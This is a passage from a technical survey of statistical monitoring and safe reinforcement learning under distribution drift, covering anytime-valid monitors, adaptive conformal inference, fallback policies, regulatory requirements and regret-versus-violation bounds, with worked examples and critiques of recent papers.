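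Their guarantee also holds when the error rate drifts, but it then applies to the average since deployment. Suppose harm occurs in 5% of the first 1,000 episodes and 15% of those that follow, and the alarm level is 10%. Even ignoring statistical noise, the average doesn't pass 10% for another 1,000 episodes. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that one can start a separate test at each time point, as in the restarted tests above. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change detector to the same problem, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in error.

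*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) constructs confidence sequences for a policy that isn't running. This allows gated deployment, in which a team collects data with the existing policy and deploys the new one as soon as the sequence shows that it is better. The existing policy can be learning in the meantime, provided that it never rules out an action the new policy might take.

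The bounds of Waudby-Smith and colleagues are also tighter than Hoeffding's when a few importance weights are very large. Suppose a trial gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights are then 5, but a few are 1,000. Hoeffding's bound depends on the largest possible weight, so it would be too wide to be useful, whereas theirs depends on how much the weighted rewards actually vary.

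One version of Waudby-Smith and colleagues' method assumes fixed performance, and its interval stopped covering the true value after an abrupt change at observation 1,000. Another version remains valid however performance changes, but its interval covers the average performance to date, which is not the quantity in the certificate. In the declining trial from earlier, where performance fell by 0.0001 per episode from 0.65, this average doesn't fall to the required 0.55 until episode 2,000, when the policy's current performance is already 0.45.

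The method also applies only to one-step decisions and passive drift. If past actions affect later rewards, the intervals still cover a well-defined average, but that average describes how the new policy would have performed after the old policy's actions. For the robot whose motors wear out, it would describe how well the robot runs on motors worn mostly by walking.

### Monitors from 2026

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) use betting to monitor a different kind of certificate, called a barrier certificate. This is a function B that gives every state of a system a non-negative number, which is at least 1 if the state is unsafe. If B never increases on average from one step to the next, a system that starts at B = 0.02 has at least a 98% chance of staying safe. When B is learned from data, that condition may be false from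 the start or become false when the environment changes.

The monitor bets at every step that B will rise. If B changes by d, the monitor multiplies the evidence by 1 + λd, where λ is the size of the bet. It sets λ from recent changes in B, giving older ones less weight, and sets it to zero while B has been falling. It also caps λ at 1/B so that the evidence can't become negative. Within a single episode, an alarm raised when the evidence reaches 1/δ then has the same guarantee as before.

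On a simulated system with a valid certificate and δ = 0.05, the monitor raised false alarms in at most 0.9% of runs from any starting state. On two systems with invalid certificates, about 80% of starting states led to more alarms than a valid certificate would allow. With a simpler monitor, which watches how far B has risen from its initial value, only about 20% did.

Cao and colleagues then tried the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained model that takes in images and instructions. They introduced faults, such as rotating the arm's commands or pushing the hand with a constant force, and stopped the arm whenever the monitor raised an alarm. In 180 runs with faults, the arm left its permitted workspace 83 times without the monitor and 19 times with it. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without faults. Some of the remaining exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, before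 enough evidence had accumulated.

This result required lowering the alarm threshold early in each episode, which raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the constant threshold, 40 of the 180 runs still left the workspace. Accepting the higher limit seems sensible when the alarm only stops an arm, but it would be harder to justify if a false alarm had serious consequences.

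An alarm here is evidence against the certificate, not a prediction of harm. In one simulated system, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid, and 47% of runs raised an alarm, but none of them became unsafe. The monitor also restarts in each episode. At δ = 0.05, a robot that runs 100 episodes a day could have five false alarms a day even with a valid certificate, and drift too slight to show up within one episode would go unnoticed however long it lasted. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing δ among the episodes if the user wants to limit false alarms across all of them, though this slows detection.

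*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) presents a monitor for cases where a team repeatedly compares new data with the same stored sample, so the comparisons are not independent. Farran's monitor checks whether a model's predicted probabilities still match outcomes and estimates when the change occurred. On a standard benchmark, it detected changes about as often as the best alternatives but took much longer to detect local drift.

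### Adjusting instead of raising an alarm

Adaptive conformal inference corrects a system continually. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced it for prediction sets, which are ranges of outcomes meant to include the true one with a stated frequency. For example, a robot might predict the area where a pedestrian will be one second from now and plan a path around it. Unlike Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control, adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the environment.

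Let α be the share of misses that the user will accept, and let α_t be the level used to build the set at time t. A lower α_t gives a larger set. After each outcome, the method updates

α_(t+1) = α_t + η(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels out nine hits, and α_t stays level only when a tenth of the sets miss.

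Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + η) / (Tη).

The share of misses approaches its target in the long run because α_t can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. When α_t falls below 0, the set includes every possible outcome and can't miss, so α_t has to rise. When α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty and always misses, so α_t has to fall. With α_1 = 0.1 and η = 0.005, the share of misses over T steps differs from the target by at most 181/T. For a target of 10%, the share must lie between about 8% and 12% after 10,000 steps, but it could still be as high as 28% after 1,000.

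The average miss rate can be close to the target even when there are long runs of misses. Suppose conditions are easy and the first 1,800 sets all contain the outcome, which raises α_t from 0.1 to 1 and makes the sets tiny. If conditions suddenly get harder, 223 sets in a row can miss before α_t falls below 0. The overall miss rate is then 223 out of 2,023, or 11%, which is close to the target. But at ten predictions a second, the pedestrian would have been outside the predicted area for 22 seconds. A larger η shortens the run of misses but makes the sets fluctuate more.

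In practice, the method can do much better than this. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict the volatility of 12 stocks, aiming for 90% coverage, and measured coverage over two-year periods. They show four stocks for which a method with a fixed α_t clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage for these stocks stayed within the range expected from chance, and it also performed well on the other eight.

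*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over the stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one, for shifts so arbitrary that the usual one is unavailable. Researchers have combined the method with formal specifications of safe behaviour to monitor systems as they run, but Cao and colleagues object that the resulting guarantees are only marginal or asymptotic and can't control false alarms at every moment. A planner also has a problem when the prediction set includes every outcome. If the set covers the whole street, no path avoids it, so the robot has to stop and needs a fallback, as it would after an alarm.

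### Falling back to a policy that may also have drifted

Returning to the safe policy after an alarm may not help, because the same drift may have damaged that policy too. The evidence for the safe policy may be even older than the withdrawn certificate. If the policy last ran 2,000 episodes ago and performance can change by 0.0001 per episode, its performance may have fallen by 0.20 since then.

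A team can prepare for this by assigning a random tenth of episodes to the safe policy throughout deployment. If returns have a standard deviation of 0.2, the team can use the 100 safe-policy episodes in each 1,000 to estimate that policy's recent average performance to within about 0.039 at 95% confidence. This reduces reward whenever the safe policy is worse, and Sahu and Wells calculated how much reward is lost by keeping evidence current. The team can lose less reward by estimating the safe policy's performance from the deployed policy's log, using the confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues. This works if the decisions are one-step and the deployed policy still takes the safe policy's actions often enough.

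Some systems have a fallback that doesn't depend on past data. Cao and colleagues locked the robot arm's joints, which kept it inside the workspace. The arm completed only 10 of 180 tasks with this stop, but the faults had already ruined most of them, and it completed only 12 without the stop. Insulin dosing has no such fallback, because giving no insulin is itself dangerous.

To issue a new certificate, the team needs data from after the change. The change may have happened hundreds of episodes before the alarm, because evidence can take that long to accumulate. The change-point tests described earlier can help to date it. The episodes that triggered the alarm are a biased sample, because the alarm was partly due to bad luck in those episodes. They can help in the search for a new candidate, but the safety test should use fresh episodes.

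The new test can require a lot of data even for a good policy. To certify a harm rate of at most 5% with δ = 0.05, an exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes requires 59 independent episodes if none causes harm, and 181 if four do. A candidate with a true harm rate of 2% would cause about four harms in 181 episodes, so it would have only a moderate chance of passing a test of that size. These figures assume the candidate runs during the test. If the safe policy runs instead, importance weighting increases the number of episodes needed.

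After an alarm, Cao and colleagues retrained the robot's policy, using the recorded runs to correct its actions. The robot then completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace once. This is evidence that the repair worked on the problems they found. However, they tested the new policy from the same initial states as the old one, so the result doesn't show how it would handle other situations, and a new certificate would need a separate test.

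Each new certificate and each new monitor also adds a chance of error. To limit the total, a team can halve the monitor's δ after every renewal. This raises the alarm threshold from 40 to 80 to 160 and keeps the sum of the false-alarm probabilities at or below 5%. In the example with a 10% harm rate, each halving delays the alarm by only about 34 episodes.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

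All of these monitors, except those that check only inputs, require data on whether harm occurred. Any delay in getting that data delays the alarm by the same amount. ELF, the fairness algorithm from the previous section, evaluates loans by applicants' savings two years later, so a monitor for it would be at least two years behind. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas accepts labels in delayed batches and requires only some of them. If the team investigates a random fifth of all episodes, the 145-episode delay becomes 725 episodes.

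Missing outcomes are more dangerous when they aren't missing at random. Suppose the true harm rate is 10%, but half of the harmed patients go to another hospital and their episodes are logged as harmless. The recorded rate is then 5%, and the monitor will probably never raise an alarm. Counting every missing outcome as a harm would be safe, but if 5% of outcomes are missing for reasons unrelated to harm, those alone use up the whole allowance for harm. Differences in reporting delay can also distort the recorded rate. If hospitals report harms within a day and confirm good outcomes after a month, the newest data will overstate the harm rate even when nothing has changed.

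A team can also monitor proxies that it observes immediately, such as the mix of patients or the doses the policy chooses. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) considers such proxies for systems that make risk decisions, and warns that benign shifts shouldn't trigger costly interventions. A proxy can't show whether the requirement still holds, but a change in one is a good reason to investigate more outcomes or collect them faster.

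### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on predetermined change control plans lets the manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device get approval for future modifications in advance. The plan describes the modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, but should not release a modification that fails its tests. Such a plan could cover retraining a dosing policy after an alarm.

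Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, under a written plan, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. If a provider has reason to think that it doesn't, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Neither the Act nor the American guidance prescribes a sequential test or a permitted rate of false alarms, so the manufacturer has to choose and defend both.

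## Learning while the environment and its constraints change

A team that retrains a policy only after an alarm can test the new version before deploying it. Some systems learn continuously and may change their policy every night, which leaves no time for such a test. In the first example, a policy that scored 0.05 above its requirement needed about 600 episodes to pass. At 20 episodes a day, that takes 30 days, and by then the tested policy would be 30 versions out of date.

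When the environment and its constraints change during learning, researchers usually prove bounds on the total reward the learner gives up and the total amount by which it exceeds its safety limit. These bounds cover the learner's whole run rather than any one policy.

### Regret and violation

The usual model is a constrained MDP that changes from one episode to the next. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) allows the rewards, transition probabilities, costs and cost limits to change. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) keeps the limit fixed and allows the costs to change. This has much the same effect as changing the limit, because safety depends only on the difference between the costs and the limit.

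Let g_i(π) be the expected cost of policy π in episode i minus the limit, so a value above zero is again unacceptable. Let π_i be the policy that the learner runs in episode i, and π*_i the best policy for that episode among those that meet the limit. Over T episodes,

dynamic regret = Σ_i [J(π*_i, i) − J(π_i, i)],

cumulative violation = Σ_i g_i(π_i).

Dynamic regret compares the learner with a policy that can change in every episode, whereas static regret uses a single policy throughout. Either way, the aim is for regret and violation to grow more slowly than the number of episodes, T, so that their averages per episode shrink towards zero.

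Under this definition of violation, an episode below the limit offsets one above it. If the expected cost is 0.1 above the limit for 5,000 episodes and 0.1 below it for the next 5,000, the cumulative violation is zero. Positive violation, Σ_i max(0, g_i(π_i)), counts only the excesses, so here it would be 500. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) uses positive violation because avoiding one collision doesn't undo an earlier one.

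### Why a learner can't always keep both low

Stradi and colleagues start from an impossibility result by Mannor and colleagues (2009). If costs can change arbitrarily, no algorithm can guarantee that regret and violation both grow more slowly than T when regret is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the limit *on average*.

For example, suppose a learner has 10,000 episodes and two actions. Action B gives no reward, and its cost equals the limit. For the first 5,000 episodes, action A gives a reward of 1, and its cost is 0.5 above the limit. After that, A gives no reward, and its cost either stays 0.5 above the limit or falls to 0.5 below it.

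If the cost falls, a policy that always chooses A meets the limit on average and earns 5,000. If the cost stays high, no policy that ever chooses A meets the limit. During the first half, the learner can't tell which will happen. If it avoids A, its regret may be 5,000. If it always chooses A, its violation may be 2,500, and it can't make up for this later because no action then costs less than the limit. Mixing the two actions reduces one loss but increases the other, and both losses are proportional to T.

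One way around this is to choose an easier comparison. Wei and colleagues compare the learner with policies that meet the limit in every episode. Such a policy can't choose A in the first half either, so a learner that avoids A has no regret. *Bandits in Flux* (Si Salem, 2026) uses a similar comparison for bandits, where each round is a single decision. Stradi and colleagues keep the harder comparison, but their bounds get worse the more the environment changes.

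The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the numbers of states, actions and steps.

| Method | Regret grows as | Violation grows as | Can good episodes cancel bad ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, total change B known | B^(1/3) T^(4/5) | Zero for very large T | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues, B unknown | B^(1/3) T^(8/9) | Zero for very large T | Yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, total deviation C known or unknown | √T + C | √T + C | No |
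| Si Salem, total change known | The smaller of √(PT) and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) | √T | Yes |
| Si Salem, total change unknown | The smaller of √P × T^(2/3) and V^(1/3) T^(7/9) | √T | Yes |

In Si Salem's bounds, V is the total change in the actions' losses, and P is the total change in the best mix of actions. When P and V are known, no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than the regret bound. The violation bound of √T doesn't depend on the amount of drift, but it assumes that one fixed mix of actions stays below the limit by some margin in every round. The learner doesn't know this mix, but it has to exist. The assumption would fail if, for example, an illness temporarily made every insulin dose risky.

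### Two ways to measure total change

Wei and colleagues define B by adding up the changes between consecutive episodes. For each step of an episode, they separately take the largest change across actions in reward, in cost and in transition probabilities. Stradi and colleagues define C by finding the fixed rewards and costs that best fit the whole run, then adding up how far each episode's true averages are from them. The two measures can differ enormously, as they do here when one action's cost changes during a run of 10,000 episodes.

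| Change in the cost | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.1 halfway and stays there | 0.1 | 500 |
| Rises steadily by a total of 0.1 | 0.1 | 250 |
| Rises by 0.5 for ten episodes, then returns | 1 | 5 |

Stradi and colleagues' bound therefore suits brief disturbances, such as a sensor that fails for an afternoon. A small permanent change makes C grow in proportion to T, and the bound then allows violations in every episode. B is a much better measure for permanent changes. They also assume that transition probabilities never change, so the bound does not cover worn motors or changing patients.

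In each episode, their algorithm looks for the most rewarding policy among those that might meet the limit, given the uncertainty about costs. To allow for drift, it widens the confidence interval for each action's cost by C/N + C/T, where N is the number of times it has tried that action. With C = 100, N = 1,000 and T = 10,000, this adds 0.11. More drift therefore makes the algorithm more willing to try policies that may break the limit, whereas a safety test that makes a deduction for drift becomes more cautious. This optimism helps the learner find good policies, and the violation bound includes the violations it causes. When C is unknown, a master algorithm runs several copies with different guesses of C and chooses which copy to follow in each episode.

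### One algorithm step by step

Wei and colleagues' main algorithm, Non-stationary Triple-Q, is model-free, meaning it estimates the value of actions without first modelling the environment. They express the safety requirement as a minimum score instead of a maximum cost. Suppose A earns 0.9 with a safety score of 0.5, B earns 0.4 with a safety score of 0.9, and the average safety score must be at least 0.7.

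The algorithm divides the run into frames of T^0.6 / B^(2/3) episodes. With T = 10,000 and B = 1, a frame has 251 episodes, and there are about 40 frames. If B is 8, a frame has 63 episodes, because old data become outdated faster. At the start of each frame, the algorithm discards what it has learned about every action and resets its estimates to the highest possible values, which is a cruder way of forgetting than a sliding window.

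Within a frame, the algorithm updates two estimates for each action in each state, one of future reward and one of future safety score. It adds a bonus to both for scarce data and another for drift. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

reward estimate + (Z/η) × safety estimate.

Z is a running total of the shortfall in the score, starting at zero, and η is T^(1/5) B^(1/3), or 6.3 in this example. At the end of each frame, the algorithm adds the required score and a small extra margin ε to Z, then subtracts the frame's average estimated score. If the result is negative, it sets Z to zero. If the policy keeps falling short, Z grows and the algorithm gives safety more weight.

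We can work through this by hand if we set ε = 0.05, ignore the bonuses and assume exact estimates. With no debt, the algorithm chooses A, and each frame of A adds 0.70 + 0.05 − 0.50 = 0.25 to Z. It chooses B only when Z/η exceeds 1.25, which requires Z to exceed 7.9. This takes 32 frames, or about 8,000 of the 10,000 episodes, during which the average score is 0.2 too low. Afterwards the algorithm alternates between A and B so that the score averages 0.75. At that surplus of 0.05, it would take another 32,000 episodes to cancel the early violation.

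This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees zero violation only when T is large enough. Even with two states, two actions, one step per episode and a policy that beats the requirement by 0.5, the paper's condition requires T to be at least about 4 × 10³⁹. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the algorithm may do much better in practice. But the theorem is not evidence that a real system will have zero violation.

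The analysis also requires drift to be spread out. According to the abstract, the environment can change arbitrarily as long as the total change stays within B. But the bonus for drift relies on a known limit on the change within any frame, and that limit times the number of frames can't exceed B. With 40 frames, the change within a frame can't exceed B/40, so a single jump larger than that breaks the assumption.

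When B is unknown, Wei and colleagues add an outer algorithm that tries different guesses and scores each one on both reward and safety. Regret then grows as T^(8/9) instead of T^(4/5). An earlier method by Ding and Lavaei requires B as an input and learns a model of the environment. Its regret grows more slowly, as T^(3/4), but its constraint violation also grows at that rate.

### What a limit on total violation leaves open

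If we ignore constants, Si Salem's √T bound allows 100 units of violation over 10,000 episodes, an average of 0.01 per episode. At 20 episodes a day, the run lasts 500 days, but the policy could exceed its limit by a full unit in 100 consecutive episodes, or five days, and still satisfy the bound. Adaptive conformal inference has the same weakness, since its errors can also cluster.

This is worse when surplus safety in some episodes can cancel violations in others. A total of 100 could consist of 2,000 units of violation in the first 100 days and 1,900 units of surplus safety afterwards. A bound of 100 on *positive* violation rules this out. It also means that at most 1,000 episodes can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more, but it doesn't determine when they happen.

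The bounds from Wei and colleagues and from Si Salem have no δ. Like the guarantee of conformal policy control, they apply only to an average, here taken over many hypothetical runs of the learner. None of these measures includes harm below the limit.

Violations are also unlikely to be spread evenly over time. A learner is most likely to break its limit just after a change, when its estimates still describe the old environment.

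### Robots that lose a leg

Coursey and colleagues looked for this pattern in three simulations. In two, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" had to run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. Every million time steps, the simulator removed or restored some of the robot's legs. In the third, a robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The task changed every two million steps.

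Coursey and colleagues compared eight algorithms, including PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that ignores safety costs. CPO (constrained policy optimisation) tries to keep the expected cost within its limit at each update. CPPO-PID penalises costs and adjusts the size of the penalty as costs rise or fall. Their own algorithm, Safe EWC, subtracts five times the cost from the reward. It also uses elastic weight consolidation, a common remedy for forgetting that discourages changes to the neural network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks.

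| Algorithm | Cheetah reward | Cheetah cost | Ant cost | Arm success rate | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 801 | 1% | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |

When the arm's task changed from the faucet to the button, CPO's violations jumped, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same. They jumped again when the button task returned. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but it completed only 14% of the arm tasks, so much of its safety may come from doing very little. The results for the running robots are more encouraging, since Safe EWC earned about as much reward there as the other safe methods. Each result averages only five training runs, and for the cheetah the difference in cost between Safe EWC and CPO is small compared with the variation across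 runs and tasks.

In an additional test, Coursey and colleagues moved the cost penalty from the reward to the network's loss function, and violations rose sharply. The penalty probably had no effect there, because the results match, to the last digit, those of the version with no cost penalty. An observed cost is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the network's weights, so adding it to the loss doesn't change the update. Coursey and colleagues suggest instead that the penalty was too weak.

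The paper offers no guarantee. Its algorithms also know when each task begins, which a deployed system would have to work out for itself.

### Constraints that follow a forecast

Three other papers from 2026, all by the same author, try to tighten a learner's constraints before conditions get worse. All three test their methods in the same driving simulator, mainly on merging onto a highway. The simulator changes conditions such as traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise.

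*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes LILAC+, a method that places a safety layer between the driving policy and the car. The layer replaces any proposed action that breaks a safety rule. It forecasts traffic conditions and adjusts rules such as the minimum gap to the car in front, tightening them further if conditions are changing faster than the learner has recently been able to handle. It also divides the remaining safety budget among the remaining steps. With 10 units left for 100 steps, each action may use at most 0.1 units, or less if the forecast is bad.

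Without constraints, the learner averaged 165.1 violations and a reward of 178. Fixed constraints cut violations to 4.8 and reward to 119, while LILAC+ cut violations to 1.6 and reward to 110. Most of the reduction in violations therefore came from having any constraints. The standard deviation for LILAC+ across 30 runs is only 0.01, which is impossible for whole-number counts averaging 1.6, so each run's figure is probably an average itself. LILAC+ reads the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could detect them on a real road.

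The paper lists five conditions for its safety properties. Detection and forecasts must be accurate enough, the rules must express the intended requirement correctly, and the division of the budget must be valid. Change must be slow enough for forecasts to stay useful, and a safe action or fallback must always exist. Every action then satisfies the rules almost by definition, so the hard part is showing that the conditions hold.

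*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) compares how fast traffic is forecast to change with how fast a driving agent can adapt. A neural network summarises current traffic as a point in an abstract space and forecasts where that point will be ten updates later. The method divides the distance between the two points by the learner's "capacity", a chosen quantile of the shifts from which it recovered during training. If the ratio exceeds 1, the method penalises risky actions in the reward, filters them out before the car acts, or does both. This definition of capacity ignores failures, so if the learner recovered from only one in ten large shifts, that one success would still count towards its capacity.

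The baseline was DQN, a standard learner, with no safety mechanism. In the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic, it broke the safety rules on 6.9% of steps, compared with 4.4% for the full method. Between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, the rates were 7.0% for the baseline, 4.0% for the full method and 3.1% for filtering alone. But traffic changed on about half of all steps, so each 1,000-step window contained roughly 500 further changes. The baseline's early and late rates are nearly equal, which suggests that the experiment doesn't isolate recovery from a single change.

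The reported violation rates also can't all follow the stated definitions. Tomashevskiy defines the peak as the highest violation rate in any 1,000-step window, so it can't be lower than the average over the early windows. Yet for filtering alone, the peak is 3.4% and the early average is 5.1%, and the version that uses only the reward penalty has the same problem. The paper doesn't fully analyse driving performance, and its proposition on filtering assumes that the estimated risks rank actions correctly.

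*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents the method with the clearest guarantee. The method forecasts traffic conditions for future episodes and uses conformal prediction to draw a region around the forecast. For any conditions in that region, it predicts a pessimistic value for the car's future clearance from other vehicles. It then simulates possible manoeuvres and accepts only those with enough clearance under the worst conditions in the region.

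The guarantee is that the car keeps its clearance for n steps with probability at least

1 − α − nq,

where α is the chance that the true conditions fall outside the region and q is the chance that a single clearance prediction is too optimistic. With n = 10 and both chances at 0.05, that is only 45%. Setting α = 0.025 and q = 0.0025 raises it to 95%, but only for ten steps. The failure probabilities add up from one block of ten steps to the next, so after 20 blocks the bound no longer guarantees anything. The theorem also assumes that the region and the predictions are as reliable as claimed after conditions change, and that an acceptable manoeuvre exists.

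The paper reports these collision rates for merging when traffic conditions had a 30% chance of changing before each episode.

| Version | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% |
| Constraint based on current conditions | 2.74% |
| Forecast conditions, without the conformal region | 2.03% |
| Full method | 0.21% |

Forecasting alone helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from allowing for errors in the forecast. The full method also let the car pass closer to other vehicles than the fixed constraint did, so it seems to have avoided collisions without keeping a larger distance.

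The rates are averages over two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, with three training runs each. Collisions also fell by more than 90% on an intersection and a racetrack not used in training. For the third new layout, an ordinary highway, the paper reports a fall from 11.76% to 0.34%, but those figures are exactly the averages of its detailed results for merging. The highway and merging rows were probably swapped, in which case the highway rate fell from 14.76% to 1.88%.

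The three papers measure safety differently, so their results can't be ranked. Together they make a reasonable case that constraints should depend on conditions, at least in this simulator, but they are much weaker evidence that the methods would work elsewhere. None compares its method with an established safe learning algorithm such as CPO.

### Attaching the guarantee to the learning procedure

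A policy that changes every day has no fixed behaviour to certify, so a guarantee has to cover the procedure that produces the policies. Seldonian guarantees already apply to an algorithm, but that algorithm stops after returning one policy. For a continual learner, the guarantee has to cover the update rule, how the learner explores and the assumed limit on total change. If an engineer adjusts the frame length after a bad month, the theorem for the old procedure no longer applies.

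One alternative is to test every update, as SPIN does, although δ then applies to each update separately. Another is to certify a fixed safety filter and let the policy behind it change freely. This works if the filter is safe for *any* policy, including ones that reach situations absent from the old data. The filter can also become outdated, as the 6.72% collision rate with a fixed constraint suggests.

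The choice depends largely on whether people can tolerate violations while the system learns. A recommender system that shows some unsuitable videos after users' tastes change can correct itself, and a frozen policy might do worse for longer. For insulin dosing, a bound that permits several very bad days is hard to accept, so slower updates with a test before each one are probably better, even if the policy lags behind changes in the patient.

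A claim about a learning procedure is also harder to check by experiment, because an entire run, with all its updates, is only one observation of the procedure. For a fixed policy, every episode is an observation, so 59 harmless episodes could certify a 5% harm rate. A learning procedure would need 59 complete runs, each within its violation limit. The four experimental papers from 2026 used three to ten random seeds per method, and a learner deployed on a single patient runs only once.
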